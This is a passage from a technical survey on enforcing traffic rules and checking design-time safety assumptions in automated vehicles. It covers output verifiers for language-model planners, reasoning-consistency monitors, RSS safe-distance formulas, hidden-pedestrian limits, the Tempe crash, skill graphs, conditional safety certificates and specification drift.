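Checking the rules therefore had a large effect, but putting them in the prompt did not. Checking also made the car brake hard in about a quarter of all steps and travel a shorter distance, partly because many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

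Only the version with set-based predictions avoided every collision. These predictions cover every movement that the assumptions about traffic allow, while a most-likely prediction assumes one future for each vehicle. The set-based guarantee holds as long as other drivers stay within those assumptions and perception is correct. A motorway simulation cannot establish either condition for real traffic. As in the earlier work on reachable sets, a non-empty set does not prove that a lawful trajectory exists, so the fail-safe plan remains essential.

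The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the language models took from 0.67 seconds (a small local model) to 5.56 seconds (GPT-4o). At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre during the check and 77 m while GPT-4o responds. Checking all 12 possible combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for one to respond. The language model therefore contributes by ranking the actions, for example by a passenger's wishes, and the proof of safety does not depend on it.

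### AutoAgent0: rejecting a plan and finding another

When a plan is rejected, the vehicle needs another, and emergency braking often leaves it stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a program that wraps around an existing driving model, much like the fallback layer by Vitelli and colleagues, but also searches for a way forward. The driving model need not use language. A separate detector describes the scene, and a rule-based verifier scores each trajectory the driving model proposes. If the verifier rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses one of 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. A program fills in distances and speeds, and the verifier checks the result. If the manoeuvre fails the check, the vision-language model receives the reasons and chooses again.

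The verifier's score is

*S* = *C* · *A* · *P* · (5*T* + 5*E* + 2*L*) / 12.

*C* is 0 if the verifier predicts a collision, *A* falls to 0.5 or 0 if the trajectory ends off the carriageway, and *P* is 0 if the vehicle would have too little time to avoid a pedestrian. A low value for any of these can be enough on its own to reject the plan. The other terms reward sufficient time to a collision (*T*), progress (*E*) and staying near the middle of a lane (*L*). A plan needs a score of at least 0.43.

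A plan that makes full progress but gets too close to another vehicle, without a predicted collision, scores 7/12 (about 0.58) and can pass. If it gets too close to a pedestrian instead, it scores 0. The developers justify the pass threshold of 0.43 on the grounds that any plan in which two of *T*, *E* and *L* are zero scores at most 5/12 (about 0.42) and so fails. The threshold is better documented than Autoware's crossing margins, but it is still a choice about acceptable risk. On 34 test routes, raising it to 0.84 eliminated collisions but left the car stuck on 12 routes, compared with 2 at 0.43.

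The score mostly covers physical safety. It has no term for traffic lights, speed limits or right of way, although the vision-language model separately checks for stop signs. Any driving lane is acceptable for *A* and *L*, so neither term would penalise passing a broken-down van through the oncoming lane, whatever line marking separates the lanes. In the main configuration, the verifier compares only the end of the trajectory with the map, so a plan could cut across a pavement and still pass that comparison.

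The developers tested each part with the driving model SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 simulated routes, half of which add unusual events.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Also with a corrected scene description | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Also with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
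| The same, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier prevented most collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because braking was its only option. Adding recovery manoeuvres solved much of that problem but led to more collisions, since driving round an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. About 67% of recovery attempts succeeded, compared with 63.5% when the model had the same limit on calls but no feedback from the verifier, and 52.7% when manoeuvres were chosen at random. The feedback helped, but much of the improvement over random choice came from giving the model a view of the scene.

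Latency weakens these results because the simulator paused while it waited for each answer. A recovery request took a median of 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 seconds with Claude Opus 5 and 8.9 seconds with a smaller model on a local computer. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 65 m in 4.7 seconds, and the scene would have changed before the answer arrived. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its tests do not show that the system protects anyone during such a delay. The approach suits blockages better than emergencies, since a car stopped behind a van can wait five seconds.

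### Stated reasoning as a specification

All the methods described so far use rules that people wrote in advance. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines whether a model's own reasoning can serve as a specification for its trajectory. If the model writes "change lanes to the left because the lead vehicle is slow" but its planned trajectory stays in the lane, a runtime monitor can detect the contradiction without being programmed with traffic laws.

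They collected 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A statement counted as reliable if the facts it cited were visible, the manoeuvre was safe and the facts justified it. One hundred statements met all three criteria, and 43 of the other 50 cited something wrong or unsupported, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. The statements were least reliable in some of the situations where traffic law matters most. Only 16 of 42 statements about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping the lane.

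Among the 100 pairs with a reliable statement, 26 trajectories did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). The difference is large but is based on nine unsafe trajectories, and one person labelled most of the pairs. The comparison excludes eight other unsafe trajectories because their statements were unreliable. The monitors depend on the statement being reliable, which people judged by hand in the study.

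Comparing a model's stated plan with its trajectory coordinates is also difficult. In one scene, the plan was to move left to avoid a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved to the right, and the car had moved left relative to its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore gave a language-model monitor the car's position relative to the lane as well as its coordinates. Using Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor found 21 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones. With coordinates alone, it found 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

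Used as a safety alarm, the better version caught 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Alpamayo's plans can change every 0.1 seconds, but the text-generating judges that Yu and colleagues timed took between 3.8 and 30 seconds with lane information. A model that outputs only probabilities for the possible answers took 0.10 seconds but made more mistakes. Requiring two alarms in a row reduced false alarms with one of the slower judges, but it also missed more of the inconsistent trajectories.

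Unlike a behaviour specification, a stated reason is produced by the model as it drives. A trajectory consistent with that reason therefore conforms to the model's own intention, which may be unlawful. The stated reason may also not describe what caused the action. Yu and colleagues cite a study, VLADriveBench, in which changing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its actions, while the reasoning of another driving model, ORION, did not influence its actions. The model by Dagda and colleagues also writes out its reasoning, but its rule reward depends only on throttle and steering, so rule feedback could change how the model drives without making its explanation more accurate.

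### Guarantees and traceability

The methods differ most in what happens when the model is about to break a rule while driving, and in what an engineer can reconstruct afterwards.

| Where the rule enters | If the model is about to break it | What an engineer can trace | When the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (Dagda and colleagues) | No intervention | The rules that shaped the reward | Retrain the model |
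| Prompt or retrieved text | The model may misread or ignore the rule | The text supplied and the model's stated reason | Replace the text |
| Reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | Override of the stated action, if the weights favour it | The formulas and weights behind the override | Edit the formula and relearn the weights |
| Output (Lin and colleagues) | Rejection, then the next proposal or the fail-safe plan | The formula and the time step at which no lawful state remained | Replace the formula |
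| Output (*AutoAgent0*) | Rejection if the score is too low | The failed criteria | Edit the score or threshold |

Only an output check covers the action the vehicle is about to take, so it is the natural place for rules that developers consider absolute. Training is still useful alongside it, because feedback could make rejections rarer, and a car under fail-safe control a quarter of the time is hardly usable. Nobody has yet measured the two together in the systems described here.

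An output check is also better at explaining why a proposal was rejected than why the model chose it. After the intersection scenario, an engineer can tell that the safe-distance rule and the rule on abrupt braking together excluded the third proposal. If the check had accepted that proposal, the engineer could see from the record that it broke no encoded rule, but not why the model ranked it third, which depends on the model's weights.

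For a pedestrian at a crossing, the trace from a decision back to the traffic code usually ends one step too early. Dagda and colleagues' priority check depends on whether a vision-language model labels someone as waiting to cross, using definitions in a prompt. The prompt therefore contains an interpretation of the law, as "near the crossing" did in the rules by Salem and colleagues. To complete the trace, engineers would have to store each version of the prompt with the provision it interprets and the reason for its wording, and log the label the model assigned on the road.

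## Checking design-time assumptions while driving

The guarantee from Lin and colleagues' set-based predictions holds only while other drivers stay within the limits the developers assumed. Every behaviour specification depends on such assumptions. Some are about other people, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or where a pedestrian might cross. Others are about the vehicle itself, such as the range of its lidar or the grip of its tyres.

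Rule monitors do not check these limits. An assumption monitor checks whether the conditions under which the developers considered a rule sufficient still hold.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The IEEE 2846-2022 standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users. Developers have to consider these assumptions when they build a safety-related model, which may be part of the planner or a separate program that checks the planner. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

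The assumptions are limits on how other road users may move, and they depend on the scenario. When the automated vehicle is following another car, the limit is on how hard that car may brake, and when the two are side by side, the limits are on how fast the other car may move sideways. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes the procedure, in which developers identify every kind of movement that could bring the other road user closer in each scenario and set a limit on it.

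The standard leaves developers to choose the values. IEEE (2026) lists two later documents that extend it. Recommended practice 3321, from April 2025, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values, and amendment 2846a, from May 2026, adds scenarios and types of road user.

IEEE's working group on behavioural safety excludes perception and prediction errors from the scope of its standard and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard also does not prescribe the automated vehicle's own behaviour or a procedure for assessing conformity, and it does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe when they meet.

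### The safe-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye and its parent company Intel published in 2017, turns such limits into rules for the vehicle. Its best-known formula gives the minimum gap to a car ahead. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, explain it term by term. With shortened symbols, it is

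*d* = *v*<sub>F</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>F</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>F</sub> + *a*<sub>F</sub>*ρ*)² / (2*b*<sub>F</sub>) − *v*<sub>L</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>L</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *v*<sub>F</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub>: the current speeds of the following and the leading car;
- *ρ*: the time the following car needs to respond once the leading car brakes;
- *a*<sub>F</sub>: the most the following car may accelerate during that time;
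- *b*<sub>F</sub>: the braking that the following car will at least achieve after responding;
- *b*<sub>L</sub>: the hardest braking that the developers expect of the leading car.

The first three terms add up to the following car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last term subtracts the distance the leading car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. If the leading car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs at least 33.3 m to stop, so the safe distance is 32.0 m. If the limit is 8 m/s², the leading car needs at least 25 m and the safe distance is 40.4 m.

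Suppose the developers assumed that the car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s², but it brakes at 8 m/s² while the following car is keeping a gap of exactly 32.0 m. If the following car performs no better than assumed, it hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. If it brakes at 4.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 m/s², it stops just in time. A cautious assumption about the car's own brakes can therefore make up for an optimistic one about the car ahead, provided the road is dry enough for the extra braking.

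### Choosing the limit

Developers can justify a limit by physics or by observation. Reich and colleagues give the example of assuming that a leading vehicle never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, which is roughly what tyres can transmit on a good road. Certad and colleagues instead used the largest value they observed in almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading one never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

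The table shows what these values would mean for the two cars at 20 m/s.

| Hardest braking expected of the car ahead | Basis | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s² | Maximum in the campus recordings | 0 m |
| 6 m/s² | Example above | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | Example above | 40.4 m |
| 9.81 m/s² | Physical argument | 45.0 m |

The first result is absurd. At 2.01 m/s², the leading car would need 99 m to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. It also gives zero at 50 km/h, the speed limit on the campus. Evidently nobody made an emergency stop during the recordings, so the data are useful for describing ordinary driving but not for setting a limit on dangerous driving. Certad and colleagues warn that some of their samples are too small, such as the three cases of a pedestrian walking along the road ahead of a car.

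A longer recording would contain harder braking, but its maximum would still depend on the recording's length. Assuming the physical limit avoids this problem but requires a gap so large that other drivers will often fill it. To choose a value between the recorded maximum and the physical limit, developers have to decide how rare an event must be before they stop allowing for it, and "credible rate of occurrence" doesn't specify a threshold.

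### People the sensors cannot see

Unlike the car ahead, a child behind a parked van is hidden, so developers have to assume both that a child may be there and how fast the child may run. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculated the speeds that such assumptions imply.

Their model treats every hidden space large enough for a person as if someone in it were about to cross. It first checks whether that person could get in front of the car before the car has passed. If so, the car must be able to stop before the point where their paths meet. For a distance Δ*s* to that point, a response time *t* and braking *a*, the speed must stay below

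√(*t*²*a*² + 2*a*Δ*s*) − *ta*.

The formula uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a response time of 1 s and braking of 6.5 m/s². These values come from standards and research, and none is a worst case. With them, the formula allows 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) at 10 m from the meeting point, 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) at 5 m, and 1.8 m/s, about the speed of a brisk walk, at 2 m.

In their simulation, a car passed three parked recreational vehicles at a distance of 0.325 m on a street with a 30 km/h limit.

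| | Hidden people ignored | Example values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit calculated | – | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even with the moderate values, the car slowed almost to a standstill at each vehicle, and Graubohm and colleagues do not consider this a suitable way to drive. It would also not prevent every collision, because a running child can be about twice as fast as the 5 km/h pedestrian in European approval tests, and deceleration on a winter road can fall below 1 m/s².

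The scenario is deliberately difficult. A wider gap reduces the problem considerably because the hidden person needs longer to reach the car's path. Sensors at the front corners also help because they can see past the front of a parked vehicle earlier than a sensor behind the windscreen, and a roof sensor can see over a low bonnet. The car can't observe whether anyone is hidden there, but it can measure all of these conditions as it approaches and apply the strict limit only where necessary.

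Existing rules give little help. German law lets drivers trust that adults on the pavement, but not children, won't suddenly run into the road. The EU regulation on automated vehicles requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues consider this reduction physically impossible in some cases.

They also find the RSS documents contradictory. Mobileye rejects extreme assumptions about hidden pedestrians as too defensive. But under RSS, the car avoids responsibility for a collision only if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. Near parked cars, that could require driving below 10 km/h before anyone appears. RSS is mainly about who is to blame, so its answer may differ from what a risk assessment would recommend.

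Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers alone should not decide which of these collisions are acceptable. This is persuasive because a driver who passes a parked van at 30 km/h risks personal liability, while a developer who assumes a pedestrian speed of 1.6 m/s makes that choice for a whole fleet. Until there is a public decision, developers can at least publish the values they use.

### The Tempe crash

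On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's automated-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how the software interpreted her.

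The software relied largely on an object's class to predict its path. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an object of the class "other" as stationary. Its design did not provide for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

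| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the neighbouring lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
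| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |

Uber's developers had deliberately added the one-second delay near the end because false alarms were common. It gave the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The developers had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was in control. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment was one of the contributing factors.

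The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and had detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 m away. At 2.5 seconds before impact, she was still nearly 50 m away. Steady braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 29 m, so the car could have stopped even after a half-second response time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 m left, it was too late to stop, but immediate braking at the same rate could have reduced the impact speed from about 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force.

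During those seconds, the software's own data already contradicted its assumptions. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 5 m between the times in the second and eighth rows of the table, yet the software repeatedly predicted that the object would stay still. A monitor that compared each prediction with the object's position half a second later, regardless of the object's class, would have found repeated mismatches. Veer and colleagues use this kind of comparison to weigh their two predictors.

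IEEE 2846 now addresses part of this failure. Its scenarios include a pedestrian or cyclist who crosses without a crosswalk or signal, and Certad and colleagues list limits for that person's speed, acceleration and turning. But the standard excludes perception errors, such as the changing classifications. A developer could therefore add the missing assumption about pedestrians, and the vehicle could still fail to track a pedestrian correctly.

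### From skill graphs to ability graphs

In Tempe, the perception software was unreliable in a way the planner did not account for. Researchers at TU Braunschweig have proposed supplying the planner with graphs of how well each part of the vehicle is working. In *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support*, Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues (2015) called the graph that engineers draw during development an ability graph and its runtime version a skill graph. In *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) reversed the names, attributing the original usage to a translation error. In the corrected terms, a skill is an activity the system must carry out, and an ability is how well it can currently do so.

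Engineers begin with a manoeuvre and break it down until they reach sensors and actuators. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, the top node depends on controlling distance and speed. Controlling distance depends on selecting the right vehicle to follow. That selection depends on detecting and tracking moving objects, which depends on the radar. Each connection has a requirement, such as how accurate the tracking must be.

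At runtime, the graph keeps its structure, but each node contains measurements of current performance. A loss of performance spreads upwards to every activity that depends on the node, though not equally. In Reschka and colleagues' example, a car close to its top speed can accelerate at only 0.1 m/s², which hardly affects its ability to keep a distance but does affect its ability to reach a higher set speed. A failure may have little effect where engineers have built in redundancy. For example, if both yaw-rate sensors fail, the car can estimate its rotation from its wheel speeds.

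Nolte and colleagues traced a requirement through such a graph for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks by driving behind them on the hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h. A hazard analysis produced 17 safety goals, one of which was to keep a safe distance from the lane marking beside moving traffic. The engineers turned this goal into a minimum distance of 0.28 m for the skill "follow hard shoulder", and then into a 0.28 m limit on how far the steering controller may overshoot its target. The vehicle monitors both the distance and the overshoot while driving.

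An engineer who finds 0.28 m in this monitor can trace it back through the skill to the safety goal and the hazard, which is impossible with the 4-second margin in Autoware's crossing module. The trace also makes other requirements easier to notice. If the vehicle aimed for exactly 0.28 m from the marking and overshot by 0.28 m, it would touch the line, so the planned path has to be further away. The monitor also relies on the camera's estimate of the marking's position. Nolte and colleagues therefore want the perception software to report the uncertainty of that estimate, with a separate plausibility check for missed or falsely detected markings.

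### How the planner uses reported performance

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the effect on the planner as a restriction of its options. The planner may choose only actions that the surroundings permit and that the vehicle can currently perform.

They give the example of two automated cars that are both about to drive straight across an intersection. One has lost its view to the rear. It should avoid changing lanes, but the loss matters little for the crossing because the car can still see every road that leads into the intersection. The other can't see anything to its left, which is more serious because traffic may come from that side. The same kind of fault can therefore be harmless or critical, depending on the manoeuvre, and a general "sensor degraded" warning would not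 distinguish the two.

Speed can be restricted in the same way. Suppose a car normally detects pedestrians reliably at 40 m, but dirt on the lidar reduces this to 20 m. With Graubohm and colleagues' values for response time and braking, the highest speed from which the car can stop within its detection range falls from 62 to 39 km/h. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a planner that receives the new range can slow it at once, but one that still uses the design value will hold that speed with no sign of a problem.

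Nolte and colleagues also apply this reasoning to the operational design domain. They see defining the domain as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one by making assumptions, which may be wrong. The vehicle therefore has to estimate how close it is to a boundary of the domain and how likely it is to cross it. Some boundaries, such as a maximum speed, are easy to check, but others, such as "light rain", require a measurement and a threshold that somebody has to justify.

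Good measurements are hard to find. A detector can output a confidence score for the objects it has found, but not the number it has missed. The 2015 and 2017 papers both leave the choice of metrics, and of the formula that combines them, largely to future research. Combining them is also risky, because if a weighted average of ten values describes perception, a complete failure of one may lower the average only slightly.

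### Building the graphs from a knowledge base

Experts usually draw skill graphs by hand, and they sometimes forget a skill or a dependency. When the operational design domain changes, they also have to find every affected graph. Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) automated most of this work in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*.

Experts still draw a basic graph for each behaviour, with the skills it requires wherever the vehicle drives. Keeping to a lane, for instance, requires the vehicle to perceive the course of the lane, estimate its own movement and control the steering. An ontology then links things that may occur on the road to the skills they require. If a user adds solid and broken lane markings to the domain, the program adds "perceive lane markings" and a more specific skill for each type. It keeps adding skills until no required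 skill is missing, and records every step so that an engineer can see why a skill is in the graph.

Experts who reviewed the generated graphs found no missing skills or dependencies. The hand-drawn graphs used for comparison had inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, in rare cases, missing skills. Jatzkowski and colleagues don't report how many graphs they compared or how many errors they found, so the size of the improvement is unclear. An error in the knowledge base would appear in every graph that uses it, but engineers would have to correct it only once.

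The generated graphs suit design better than monitoring. For example, they contain a separate skill for each type of traffic sign, while a runtime monitor mainly has to check whether the vehicle can still read signs at all. The first version also omits roadworks and weather. It leaves out weather because weather affects how well a skill works, not whether the vehicle needs it, but a runtime monitor mainly has to assess how well skills work. The method therefore supplies the structure of an ability graph, but engineers still have to add the measurements.

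In *Online self-adaptive behavior of mobile robots through skill knowledge graphs*, Vanderseypen, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025) let a robot query a skill knowledge graph while it was moving. When a second robot wanted to enter the same corridor, the first found a valid way in the graph to drive with two lanes instead of one and changed its settings. The test involved two indoor robots, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it is fast or reliable enough for road traffic.

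### Proving that a skill keeps its guarantee

A graph shows which skills a manoeuvre depends on, but not that the requirements on the lower skills are sufficient for the higher ones. Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove this with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion. Each skill has a small model of its controller and of the vehicle's movement. The proof has to show that, if the skills below keep their guarantees, this skill keeps its own:

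assumptions → [model] guarantee.

The brackets mean that the guarantee holds after every possible run of the model. The guarantee then becomes an assumption for the skills above.

In their example, one skill controls the roadworks vehicle's speed and must keep it at or below 2.7 m/s. The skills below it guarantee that acceleration never exceeds 4 m/s² and that the brakes achieve at least 5 m/s². The controller may accelerate only if the current speed is below the limit by at least 4 m/s² times the longest interval between two control decisions. If that interval is 0.1 s, the difference must be at least 0.4 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 2.29 m/s may therefore accelerate, because it can reach at most 2.69 m/s before the next decision, but a vehicle travelling at 2.35 m/s may not.

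Proving skills separately also saves work. Knüppel and colleagues verified two skill graphs, one for following the vehicle ahead and one for following the hard shoulder, then combined them. Reusing finished proofs took 32,662 steps, about 53% fewer than the 69,093 needed to prove each graph from scratch. They also found deliberately introduced errors easier to locate than in a single model of the whole system, but they describe this as an initial result from one case study.

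The proof depends on the conditions at the bottom of the graph, and most of the difficult ones concern perception. One requirement allows an error of 0.03 m/s in the estimated speed, but the printed controller compares the limit with the true speed. A vehicle that measures 2.29 m/s may be travelling at 2.32 m/s and could reach 2.72 m/s, just over the limit. Engineers can correct this by enlarging the margin. Object detection errors are harder to include because no simple bound describes them.

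The most useful part of such a proof at runtime may be its list of assumptions. If the proof assumes the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² or more, the vehicle has to monitor whether its brakes and the road still allow this. Once they don't, the proof no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Conditional safety certificates

A vehicle that detects a broken assumption can only stop, or continue without a valid safety argument, unless it has a prepared response. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, contain several guarantees that engineers have certified at design time, each with the conditions under which it holds. The vehicle checks these conditions while driving and uses the best guarantee whose conditions are met. Some conditions are runtime evidence, which the vehicle monitors itself, and others are demands that another system has to meet.

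Reich and colleagues describe ConSerts for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first, and software controls the speed of the second. The second truck receives the first truck's speed by radio and uses it in the RSS formula to calculate its gap. If the reported speed is higher than the actual speed, the second truck overestimates how far the first will travel while braking and follows too closely.

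The first truck can determine its speed from its wheel-speed sensors or calculate it from the engine speed. If both methods work, it guarantees that the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. If the wheel-speed sensors fail, it guarantees only that the reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high. The second truck then switches to its next guarantee and keeps a larger gap. It also requires a radio delay below 300 milliseconds and a reliable measurement of its own speed.

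The last column of the table applies these errors to the two cars from the earlier example, with a braking limit of 6 m/s² for the car ahead.

| Evidence in the leading vehicle | Reported speed too high by at most | Guarantee | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speed sources work | 2 km/h | High quality | 33.9 m |
| Only the engine-based calculation works | 4 km/h | Medium quality | 35.6 m |
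| Neither works | No limit | None; driving close together ends | – |

Losing a sensor adds less than 2 m to the safe distance in this case, while designing for the larger error from the start would add that distance on every trip. Reich and colleagues argue more generally that a worst-case assumption applies all the time, whereas a measurement lets the vehicle prepare for the worst case in its current situation. Reduced braking has a larger effect. If the following car's braking falls from 4 to 3 m/s² on a wet road, its safe distance rises from 32.0 to 50.4 m, provided that the car ahead can still brake at 6 m/s².

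The monitor then becomes part of the safety argument, so it has to be as dependable as the function it protects. Reich and colleagues assign their platoon the highest integrity level in ISO 26262, and the monitoring has to meet the same level. This is feasible for wheel speeds, where engineers can compare independent measurements, but much harder for a condition such as "the camera detects all pedestrians within 40 m".

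A certificate also covers only the conditions engineers thought of. If nobody included dirt on the lidar, all the listed evidence can be valid while the guarantee is false. ConSerts make the response to known changes predictable, and their logic is simple enough to inspect, but they do not reveal missing assumptions.

### What the vehicle can observe in time

Assumptions differ in when a vehicle can discover that they are wrong.

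| Assumption | What could contradict it | When the vehicle can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar has its normal range | Sensor self-tests, missing reflections | Usually before it matters |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² | Temperature, rain, wheel slip | Often before, but with uncertainty |
| Nobody crosses outside a crosswalk | A person moving towards the lane | Seconds before, if tracking works |
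| The car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | Its measured deceleration | Only once it is braking |
| Nobody steps out from behind the van | A person appearing | Possibly too late to stop |
| People rarely step out from behind vans | Counts from many trips | Never on a single trip |

Runtime monitoring works best for assumptions about the vehicle's own condition, because the vehicle can check them continuously and slow down in advance. Assumptions about what other road users will do next can fail at any moment, even if they have held so far. Detecting such a failure helps prevent a collision only if the vehicle has kept a safety margin, like the car that could brake at 4.8 m/s² when the developers had assumed 4 m/s²; otherwise the monitor can only record the cause.

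The direction of an assumption's error also matters. If Salem and colleagues' cautious assumption about pedestrians near a crossing is wrong, the car loses a few seconds and gets evidence against the assumption. If the permissive assumption behind Autoware's timeout is wrong, the evidence is a person stepping into the road as the car moves off. Developers therefore tend to get frequent, harmless evidence against cautious assumptions and rare, dangerous evidence against permissive ones. If they adjust both kinds in response to what they observe most often, the vehicle will gradually become less cautious.

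Near misses can correct some of this bias. If a driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car stops in time, the assumed limit of 6 m/s² has been exceeded without harm, but only a monitor that compares the measured braking with the assumption will report it. Developers can find errors long before a collision if the fleet records these events and its monitors also log untested situations.

Even a fleet needs a great deal of driving to check assumptions about rare events. Suppose developers assume that someone steps out in front of the car at most once in every million parked vehicles it passes. If the events are independent, the fleet would have to pass about three million parked vehicles without a case to support this with 95% confidence. The assumed rate would then apply to the streets and times of day in the sample, and a route past a primary school at the end of lessons might need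 a different rate.

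## Keeping the specification and the deployed software in agreement

When fleet data show that drivers ahead sometimes brake at 8 m/s², although the developers assumed a limit of 6 m/s², someone has to correct the assumption, the safe-distance parameter derived from it, and the tests that used the old value, and then install the new software in every vehicle. If any of these steps is missed, the specification and the deployed software no longer agree. This divergence is called specification drift, and it can start in either the specification or the software.

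### How drift begins

Suppose a court decides that a person who stands beside a zebra crossing looking at a phone does not "foreseeably" intend to cross. In the method by Salem and colleagues, developers would first update the legal opinion to cite the decision, then change the rule that infers an intention to cross. In a rule-based planner, they would next change a condition or a timeout. In a learned planner, they would change the labels, the reward or the selection of training scenes. The tests would also have to change, because a test written under the old interpretation would still require the car to stop and would fail software that follows the new one.

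A new region affects more of these items at once. The developers need a different traffic code, other lane markings in the knowledge base, new maps and probably more training data. They also have to review assumptions that nobody regarded as regional, such as how close to a crossing people usually wait.

Retraining is harder to notice because it changes the weights but not the law or the requirements. But evidence about the old weights may not apply to the new ones. Parameters that developers tuned for the old model, such as the one that sets how much influence the rules have in RuleFuser, may not suit the new model either.

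Field events can expose a gap anywhere in the chain. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The vehicles had detected the water in these cases, so the fault lay in their response. Developers would have to find out whether nobody had specified a stop or the planner had failed to carry out a specified one, because only the first error calls for a new requirement.

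| Trigger | Changes first | Has to follow | Easily overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law or court decision | Legal source and its interpretation | Rule, code or training data, release | Tests that still expect the old behaviour |
| New region | Legal sources, maps | Rules, thresholds, training data, tests | Assumptions about local habits |
| Retrained planner | Weights | Repeated tests, new safety evidence | Parameters tuned to the old model |
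| Field event | Assumption or requirement | Parameter or rule, new test, release | Other rules that rely on the same assumption |

### Checking changed requirements for contradictions

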